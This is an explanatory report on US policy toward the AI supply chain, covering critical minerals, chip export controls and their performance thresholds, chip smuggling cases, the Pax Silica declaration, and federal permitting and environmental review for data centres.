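# US policy on the AI supply chain: strategic infrastructure or environmental matter

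## What the AI supply chain is and two ways to govern it

The AI supply chain consists of the minerals, computer chips, data centres, electricity and water that artificial intelligence depends on. A company that trains a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips running day and night, in buildings that can draw as much power as a small city. Other companies, often in other countries, design those chips, manufacture them and refine the metals inside them.

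Since October 2022 the US government has governed this chain mainly as a strategic asset. It restricts who may obtain the most advanced chips, and since 2025 it has also tried to speed up construction of data centres and power plants at home. Environmental groups, some legislators and many residents near the new sites want officials to give more weight to the supply chain's effects on air, water, land and climate.

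### The stages of the chain

Chips are mostly silicon, but making them and the equipment around them takes many other materials. Gallium and germanium go into power electronics and optical links, and rare earths go into the magnets of hard drives and cooling fans. Refining capacity usually limits supply more than ore does. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and refines about nine-tenths of its rare earths. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States, and it suspended the ban eleven months later. Refiners recover gallium mainly as a by-product of aluminium production, so a higher price does not quickly increase supply. The harm at this stage falls on the places around mines and refineries. Mines clear land and leave heaps of waste rock, and separating rare earths takes strong acids and can leave radioactive residue.

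Few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips on the open market, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Capacity is scarce at the foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, takes this scarcity into account. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company that wants to sell certain chips to China to certify that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from American customers. Chip factories also consume large volumes of purified water and use fluorinated gases, some of which trap thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide.

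A data centre houses the chips. It needs land, fibre-optic links, cooling equipment and heavy electrical gear such as transformers, and a delay in any one can hold up the whole project. The largest sites use a lot of electricity. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14318, 2025) sets its threshold for an AI data centre project at 100 megawatts of new demand, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes. Neighbours live with noise from the cooling fans and exhaust from diesel backup generators.

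A region may run short of electricity because it has too few power plants, too little transmission capacity, or a long queue for grid connections. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14141, January 2025) warned that new data-centre demand could take clean power away from other users, leave the grid without adequate supply, or raise the grid's emissions. Gas and coal plants also pollute the local air, and households may have to pay for grid upgrades that a data centre made necessary.

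Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, which can strain supplies in a desert town even at volumes that would hardly matter beside a large river. Operators can switch to cooling systems that evaporate little or no water, but these usually need more electricity, and many power plants also consume water. An official who considers only on-site water use can therefore approve a design that shifts water use to a power plant elsewhere.

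### Four questions to put to any measure

The strategic approach governs the AI supply chain to secure national advantage by expanding capacity at home and among partners and limiting it for rivals. The environmental approach aims to measure and limit emissions, water use, mining damage and local harm. Four things help show which approach a measure follows: its stated purpose, what triggers it, which agency decides, and what counts as success.

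BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is a clear example of the strategic approach. Its stated purpose is to preserve American technological superiority and the security benefits of leading in AI. When an exporter applies to send one of the listed chips to China or Macau, BIS and other reviewing agencies decide on the application. The rule succeeds if China's computing capabilities do not overtake those of the United States and American buyers do not wait longer for their orders. Exporters must report each chip's peak power consumption as one of the specifications that identify the chip, not as an environmental measure.

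An example of the environmental approach is the construction permit that the Clean Air Act requires for a large new source of air pollution, such as a bank of gas turbines beside a data centre. The permit is meant to protect public health and air quality. Whether the turbines need one depends on the tonnage of pollutants they could emit in a year. In most places a state air agency decides whether to issue it, under the supervision of the Environmental Protection Agency. The permit succeeds if the operator installs the required pollution controls and the air stays within national standards. The same rules apply whether the turbines power an AI model or a cement works. Much of the environmental law that applies to the AI supply chain is similarly general and decades older than the AI industry.

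Stated purpose is the weakest of these tests on its own, because officials can describe almost any large project as a security matter. Under Executive Order 14318, a data centre or supplier project can qualify for federal help in four ways, one of which is protecting national security. Triggers and measures of success are more informative because they determine what an official must consider before signing.

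A single measure can also serve both aims. Executive Order 14141, which Executive Order 14318 revoked six months later, justified domestic data centres on national security grounds. It also called for new clean power generation to match their construction, and directed officials to favour federal sites where building would do little harm to neighbours and endangered species. The two approaches therefore differ in their priorities, and the difference is clearest when speed or national advantage conflicts with environmental protection.

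### Export licensing and environmental review

Much of US policy on the chain rests on two statutes that work in very different ways.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises BIS to list controlled goods and technologies and require a licence to export them. BIS defines controlled chips by their technical characteristics and specifies the destinations for which exporters need a licence. It consults other departments on applications, and officials judge them under a published review policy. They may weigh each sale case by case or apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. The review policy matters even when the licence requirement stays the same. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies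 are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point.

ECRA also covers some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and the re-export of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. Violators face fines and, for wilful offences, prison.

Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and take public comments before they issue a final one. ECRA exempts BIS from that duty, and the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. The exemption makes practical sense because buyers with months of warning could stockpile chips before BIS restricted them. But unless BIS chooses to invite comments, chipmakers, foreign governments and others affected may have no formal chance to point out a mistake until the rule is in force. ECRA also shields BIS's decisions from the usual way of challenging federal agencies in court.

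The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions before they act. It applies to "major Federal actions", which can include granting a permit, leasing public land or funding a project. A data centre built on private land with no federal permit or funding generally needs no NEPA review, whatever its size.

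Where NEPA does apply, the depth of study depends on the likely harm:

- A **categorical exclusion** covers a class of actions that an agency has found normally harmless. The agency checks for unusual circumstances, such as a protected species on the site, and otherwise goes ahead without a detailed study.
- An **environmental assessment** is a shorter study of whether the effects will be significant. If the agency concludes that they will not, it issues a finding of no significant impact and the review ends there.
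- An **environmental impact statement** is the full study, for actions with significant effects. The agency compares the project with alternatives, including not building it, and must ask for public comment when it announces the study.

In 2023 Congress set a deadline of one year for an assessment and two years for an impact statement, though agencies can extend both.

Under NEPA, an agency that has honestly studied a harmful project may still approve it. Opponents can sue over an inadequate study, and a court can order the agency to redo it, but in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on what a study must contain. The power to refuse a project on environmental grounds comes from other laws, such as the Clean Air Act. An administration that wants faster approvals can therefore pursue them without changing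 NEPA's text, by creating more categorical exclusions, treating fewer decisions as major federal actions, or both, as Executive Order 14318 does.

### Minerals policy and Pax Silica

At the minerals stage, US policy aims mainly to reduce dependence on China. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for domestic mines. That July the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for its main product for ten years. The guarantee addresses Western investors' fear that Chinese producers will expand output and push the price below what a new mine needs to stay in business. The government has also looked for suppliers abroad. In February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio convened a Critical Minerals Ministerial, which India attended shortly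 before it joined Pax Silica, as the Lokmat Times (2026) reported.

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is the State Department's main initiative on AI supply chains. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) gives the text, which covers most of the chain: mineral refining and processing, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport, energy and data centres. The signatories define economic security as "reducing excessive dependencies and forging new connections with reliable partners". They do not name China, but they promise to act against dumping and overcapacity, two standard Western complaints about Chinese industry. The Atlantic Council's *Three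 elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) explicitly describes the aim as competing with China.

The declaration contains nothing on emissions, water use or mining damage. Judged by the four questions, it is a strategic measure, though a loose one, because it is non-binding and no event triggers an obligation under it.

Pax Silica's membership grew quickly in 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January, India in February, and Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway in the spring. Officials from 35 countries and regions attended a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the European Union's signature on the summit's first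 day, and the Star-Telegram reported that the Netherlands had signed earlier that week. Italy signed on 31 July, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. A separate statement on access to AI had 35 signatories.

Critics call the initiative unfocused and centred on the United States, and point to the absence of Canada and Mexico. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports these objections but still considers the initiative the best-placed grouping of its kind.

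Environmental objections have come from places that would host the new industry. The Philippine government plans a 4,000-acre AI and manufacturing hub at New Clark City, north of Manila. The farmers' federation Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas called the plan a "massive sellout" that would displace farming and fishing communities, and other groups warned of heavier nickel and copper mining. Ceferino Rodolfo, a Philippine trade undersecretary, responded that the foreign companies would have to pay for any social costs they cause. The declaration contains no standard that either side could invoke, so any protection for those communities has to come from Philippine law or from terms the Philippine government negotiates.

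On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on a common framework for identifying technologies and infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and data systems, that need protection from theft, disruption or hostile control. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on subjects including supply-chain cooperation and security, and none has an environmental title. The agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026), so its practical effect depends on what the members do at home.

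### Main measures, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Measure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Chips |
| 3 June 2023 | Congress sets deadlines and page limits for NEPA reviews | All stages |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits and extends them to more countries | Chips |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Chips |
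| 14 January 2025 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure and clean power | Data centres, electricity |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing of advanced AI chips | Chips |
| 20 March 2025 | President Trump orders faster permits for domestic mines | Minerals |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Chips |
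| 23 July 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14318; the White House releases its AI Action Plan | Data centres, electricity |
| 12 December 2025 | Seven countries sign the Pax Silica Declaration | Most stages |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens some chip exports to China to case-by-case review | Chips |
| February 2026 | Secretary Rubio convenes the Critical Minerals Ministerial | Minerals |
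| 25 June 2026 | The European Commission announces that the EU has signed the Pax Silica Declaration | Most stages |
| 15 November 2026 | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration | Most stages |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS issues a further chip rule | Chips |

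## Deciding who may have advanced AI chips

An exporter of AI chips must determine how powerful the chip is, where it is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and who will use the computing power remotely. If these facts mean the sale needs a licence, BIS and other agencies review it under the policy for that kind of sale. In October 2022, most cases depended only on the chip and its destination. BIS added the other checks as Chinese buyers found alternative ways, many of them legal, to get the same computing power.

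### Measuring the chip

BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the multiplication puts different number formats on one scale. If a chip supports several formats, BIS uses the highest result.

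Nvidia's data sheet for its H200 chip lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping calculations that involve zeros. BIS uses the figure without sparsity, which is half as large, and multiplying that 1,979 by eight gives a TPP of 15,832. Using the data sheet's figure would give nearly 32,000 and put the chip in the wrong legal category. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion such operations without sparsity, for a TPP of about 36,000.

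The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia responded by offering Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power of its best chips but had slower links. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could assemble the same power from many small chips, each below the limit.

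The strictest category now covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the lower category's thresholds. But its memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's flagship at the time, and memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model rather than training a new one. The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to grant them three months later.

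In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor), more chipmaking equipment and some chip-design software. These controls make it harder for Chinese companies to build substitutes for the chips they cannot buy.

### Sorting the destinations

The 2022 licence requirement applied to China. A year later BIS extended it to other countries of concern, including Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to every country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed group, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Macau the same way.

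BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for the most advanced chips everywhere outside the United States and sorted countries into three tiers:

- Companies based in 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy without a licence once they had certified that they met certain conditions.
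- Embargoed countries and Macau stayed under a presumption of denial.
- Every other country had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for ordinary licensed sales through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to double.

Small orders in the middle tier needed only notice to BIS, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H200s. A data-centre company that passed a security review could go well beyond the country ceiling. Its allowance in each country would have risen from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5 billion in 2027. BIS calculated that this limit would keep the company roughly a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

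BIS argued that because training a leading model takes a very large cluster of chips, officials could control where large clusters are located and leave most of the trade alone. Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement, and with a worldwide requirement officials could have seen where the chips were going. It would also have given developers time to find the risks of each generation of models before the means to build them spread. Foreign customers could still have used American models over the internet.

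Industry and several allies objected. The favoured list left out Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, and the European Commission complained that it divided the EU's single market. Nvidia warned that customers who were denied American chips would buy Chinese ones. They could do so only if China had enough chips to export, and in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese buyers. The allies' objection was stronger, because a limit on chips could offend a friendly government even if its country never reached it.

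On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the rule burdensome and said that it would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Kessler told enforcement officers not to apply it, and BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission. That regulation took eighteen months, and the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026.

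According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS's November rule deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. BIS kept an exception that lets private manufacturers receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them. It also kept the worldwide reach of the rule that brings foreign-made chips under US law if their makers used American technology.

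Instead of tiers, the administration has used deals with individual countries and a shorter list of risky ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Even at the B200's lower rating, either purchase would exceed the Diffusion Rule's ceiling for ordinary sales to a whole country. A year later BIS restored the pre-2025 list of destinations and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

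### Finding the parent company and the remote user

Since 17 November 2023, a sale to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau has needed a licence, wherever the chips are going. This includes sales to a Chinese cloud provider's subsidiary in Ireland. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this headquarters and parent test into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters asked whether the test had lapsed with it.

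BIS answered only a year later, stating in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test predated the Diffusion Rule and had stayed in force throughout. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, pointed out in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) that moving the test within the regulations had also made it harsher. Under the 2023 version, an exporter broke the rule only if it knew about the Chinese parent, but liability is now strict, so an honest mistake is also a violation. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep running chips they already had.

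The parent test did not restrict renting. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them from a Malaysian company's data centre. BIS first tried warnings, saying in May 2025 that it might blacklist foreign companies that trained models for Chinese military or weapons purposes, even if they had broken no export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

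Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. That is about 760 H200s (at 15,832 TPP each) or 333 B200s. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a cluster of about 32 million TPP.

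BIS counts data centres that work as a single system together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer across them. The rule also applies when an operator changes customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected companies. Those chips would be better suited to running finished models than to training a large one, which needs fast links between all the chips. Morrison Foerster expects public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027, to focus on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

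*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Because BIS normally drafts its own rules, this suggests that the White House took a close interest in the decision.

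### Applying the review policy

Under the January 2026 rule, chips for buyers in China are eligible for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, and officials appear to have set the limits just above its specifications. The B200 exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s.

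The conditions require an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The seller must certify that American customers will not lose out, describe the buyer's security, and list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so they must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. In January 2026, President Trump put a 25% tariff on them as they enter the United States.

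The rule also caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at 50% of the computing power that American customers have received from that same chip since it went on sale. If Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it may send up to 300,000 to China. Sales of B200s do not raise the H200 ceiling, so the ceiling will stop growing once American buyers have moved to newer models. A chip designed only for China would have a ceiling of zero. The cap can still be generous. Once American customers have bought more than 100,000 H200s, China's potential allowance is larger than the one the Diffusion Rule would have given Poland for ordinary sales through 2027.

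The table applies all the checks to some invented sales, as the rules stood at the end of November 2026.

| Sale | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| 1,000 B200s to the same company | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| 1,000 H200s to that company's subsidiary in Ireland | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
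| 1,000 H200s to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia | Licence needed because of the destination |
| 1,000 H200s to a French-owned data centre in France that rents them all to the Shanghai company | Licence needed because 15.8 million TPP is above the remote-access threshold |
| 500 H200s to the same French data centre for the same customer | No licence needed under the remote-access rule |

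The first and third rows differ because the January rule relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States to buyers located in China or Macau. BIS will therefore consider an H200 sale to a company in Shanghai on its merits, but will presume that a sale to the same company's Irish subsidiary should be denied.

### Smugglers and shell companies

Each check depends on the exporter knowing, or truthfully reporting, where chips end up. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s with false shipping papers. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian buyer that had ordered about $2.5 billion worth. According to the indictment, the group set out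 thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If so, even visiting the data centre may not show whether the chips are still there.

Court cases cover only the smugglers who get caught. People outside the trade can see little of the rest, so estimates of its size are very uncertain. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

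Nvidia long played the problem down. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News (December 2026) in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. The hearing followed reports, summarised by Johnson, of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang, according to Newsweek (December 2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

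Shell companies have also deceived chip manufacturers. Huawei has been on a US blacklist, the Entity List, since 2019, and TSMC may not make AI chips for it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei after intermediaries placed the orders. Each of Huawei's leading chips uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips before losses in assembly. BIS now tells foundries to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, and the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

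In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would have made it harder for those companies to buy chips through unlisted subsidiaries. Six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). In exchange, China paused its new controls on rare-earth exports, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

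### The effect on China

The controls appear to have limited how much computing power China has without preventing its companies from building strong models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues collected public data on 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. The United States had about 75% of the sample's total computing performance and China had 15%. The sample covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose theirs, so the true gap may be narrower. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so China would be somewhat behind even without controls.

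China's own chip production is more direct evidence, because the equipment and memory controls affect it. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who supports the controls, compared Huawei's published plans and likely output with Nvidia's. He estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. The forecast depends heavily on how many working chips Chinese factories can make, which is a closely guarded number.

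Huang has called the controls a failure, arguing that they gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. By his account, Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% to zero by October 2025. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon reported that its revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier. Those sales fund research and give programmers a reason to learn to program Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's.

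Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. It set up its main national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed the sales. Beijing also resisted when Washington opened H200 sales in January 2026. Nvidia told investors in February that Washington had approved small numbers of H200s, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

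Both sides may be right about different parts of the industry. The controls on chips have raised demand for Chinese designs, while the controls on equipment and memory have limited their supply. If so, the restrictions on chipmaking tools matter more in the long run than the decision on any one Nvidia chip, and Huang's argument will get stronger if Chinese firms learn to make those tools themselves.

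### What the rules weigh

None of these decisions includes an environmental criterion. The January 2026 rule is based on American supply, the buyer's security and the risk of military use. The November rule addresses diversion and Chinese companies' access to computing power. The Diffusion Rule mentioned climate change, but only as a problem that AI might help to solve.

The controls still have environmental effects. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable system but drew nearly four times the electricity. A Chinese operator that has to use the Huawei system therefore needs more than twice as much electricity for the same work, from a grid that still gets more than half its electricity from coal.

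Chip rules can also determine where demand for electricity arises. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company with worldwide approval to build data centres would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could have put no more than 7% in any one country outside the favoured list. BIS chose those shares for security reasons, but they would also have required American grids to supply most of a fast-growing industry. The rule set no conditions on how the electricity was generated.

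## Approving and powering a data centre

A data centre in the United States needs land, permits and a power supply, and no single office grants all three. On private land, a developer deals mostly with a city or county, a state air agency and a utility. The federal government gets involved when the project needs federal land, money or permits. President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 in July 2025 to speed up those steps.

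### Qualifying for faster treatment

The order's benefits go to Qualifying Projects, which are data centre or supplier projects that meet any one of four tests: at least $500 million in committed capital spending, more than 100 megawatts (MW) of added electrical load, protection of national security, or designation by the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy. Every data centre project meets the load test, because the order's definition of a data centre project includes the same 100 MW threshold. The other tests matter mainly to suppliers. For example, a transformer factory that draws only 20 MW can qualify by committing at least $500 million in capital spending.

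Suppliers include chip factories, as well as the power plants and power lines that serve a data centre. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and other sources of dispatchable power (electricity that a plant can produce on demand), but not wind or solar farms.

A Qualifying Project becomes eligible for loans, grants, tax incentives, purchase agreements and faster reviews, but qualifying does not mean the project is approved.

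### Finding federal land

Most developers build on private land. For those that want federal land, there are four main legal routes.

| Route | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BLM right-of-way | The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages most federal public land in the West, lets a company use land for facilities such as pipelines and power lines | The law does not name data centres among the permitted uses |
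| BLM lease | BLM rents out land for commercial or industrial use, normally after public notice and competitive bidding | The developer may lose the site to a rival |
| Energy Department site | The department leases spare land at a laboratory or former nuclear weapons site | There are few sites, and some have contaminated ground |
| Military lease | An armed service leases land on a base by competition | The project must fit the base's security and mission |

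The Energy Department chose four sites for data centres in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Three months later the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres on five bases. Many of these sites already have high-capacity power lines and guarded perimeters, which most desert land lacks.

BLM has so far used rights-of-way, but their legality for data centres is in doubt, and no court has settled the question. Groetzinger (2026), in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, notes that the 1976 law on public lands lists water systems, pipelines, electricity, communications, roads and railways as uses for a right-of-way. A data centre would probably have to qualify under a catch-all for other facilities "in the public interest". Groetzinger, who writes for the Center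 for Western Priorities, a conservation group, argues that a data centre mainly benefits private industry and belongs under a lease. BLM could answer that national AI capacity is a public interest, or that a data centre is part of a communications system.

### Environmental review and permits

The order seeks to reduce the number of full studies under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in two ways.

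One measure is wider use of categorical exclusions. Agencies had ten days to list existing exclusions that others could borrow, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality is to coordinate new ones. An agency could, for example, more easily justify an exclusion for laying fibre-optic cable beside existing roads than for a whole campus that uses as much electricity as a city.

The other way is to count fewer kinds of federal aid as a "major Federal action", the trigger for NEPA. Suppose a company plans a $1 billion data centre on private land and needs nothing from the federal government except a grant. If the grant covers 40% of the cost, or $400 million, the agency presumes that it lacks substantial control over the project, and no NEPA review follows. At 60%, or $600 million, the presumption no longer applies, and the agency must decide whether it has enough control for NEPA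 to apply. An agency that only pays invoices might decide that it does not, while one that approves the site and design would probably have to do a review.

The percentage matters much less if the same company wants BLM land, because NEPA applies to the grant of land even without federal money. A court could also reject the 50% threshold. Congress exempted aid that leaves an agency without enough control but set no percentage, so a judge could find that an agency that provided 40% of the funding and had a say over the design had enough control.

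If a review does go ahead, the project can be placed in FAST-41 under the order. FAST-41 is a permit-tracking system that Congress created in 2015. For a "transparency project", officials post the permit schedule on a public website, the Permitting Dashboard. For a "covered project", agencies must also agree on a timetable and justify delays, and opponents have two years to sue over a permit instead of the usual six. A typical entry on the dashboard is for a 500 MW solar project that Clearway Energy Group proposed on BLM land in Nevada. It lists BLM as the lead agency and shows that none of the four reviews is complete, with an estimated completion date of September 2028. Covered status is mainly for projects that need NEPA review, so the company with the 40% grant would normally be ineligible and would have little use for it.

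A developer that fills in wetlands or streams needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps issues nationwide permits, which approve a type of work in advance, for work that does only minor damage. The order directed the Army to consider a nationwide permit for Qualifying Projects. In January 2026 the Corps added data centres to its existing nationwide permit for commercial buildings, which covers the loss of up to half an acre of wetland or stream.

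A federal agency must consult government biologists if its decision may affect a protected species. The order calls for a single consultation to cover common construction work at the chosen federal sites over the next ten years, so that agencies need not consult separately on each fence or access road. Interior also rewrote its NEPA procedures in February 2026, giving companies more scope to prepare the environmental documents themselves, according to the law firm Beatty & Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026).

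### Townsite Solar 2

The first data centre that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved had problems during review. In 2023 BLM approved a solar farm of up to 19 MW, with batteries, on about 76 acres near Boulder City, Nevada. In 2025 the developer, Texas-based Townsite Solar 2, asked to amend its right-of-way and build a data centre instead. The data centre would have four buildings totalling 300,000 square feet and draw 167 MW, more than three times Boulder City's peak demand.

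The company was also seeking a lease on city land less than half a mile away. A city planning board voted against the project, but the City Council had the final say, according to E&E News' *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center*. The Bureau of Land Management approved the federal site on 26 June 2026, before the council had voted, and cited Executive Order 14318 in its announcement, *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*. The company then withdrew its city application, according to *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to federal land* (Solis, 2026).

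BLM used a Determination of NEPA Adequacy instead of preparing a new environmental study. The determination is a checklist by which an agency decides that an earlier study already covers a new proposal. BLM concluded that the data centre was "substantially the same" as the solar farm.

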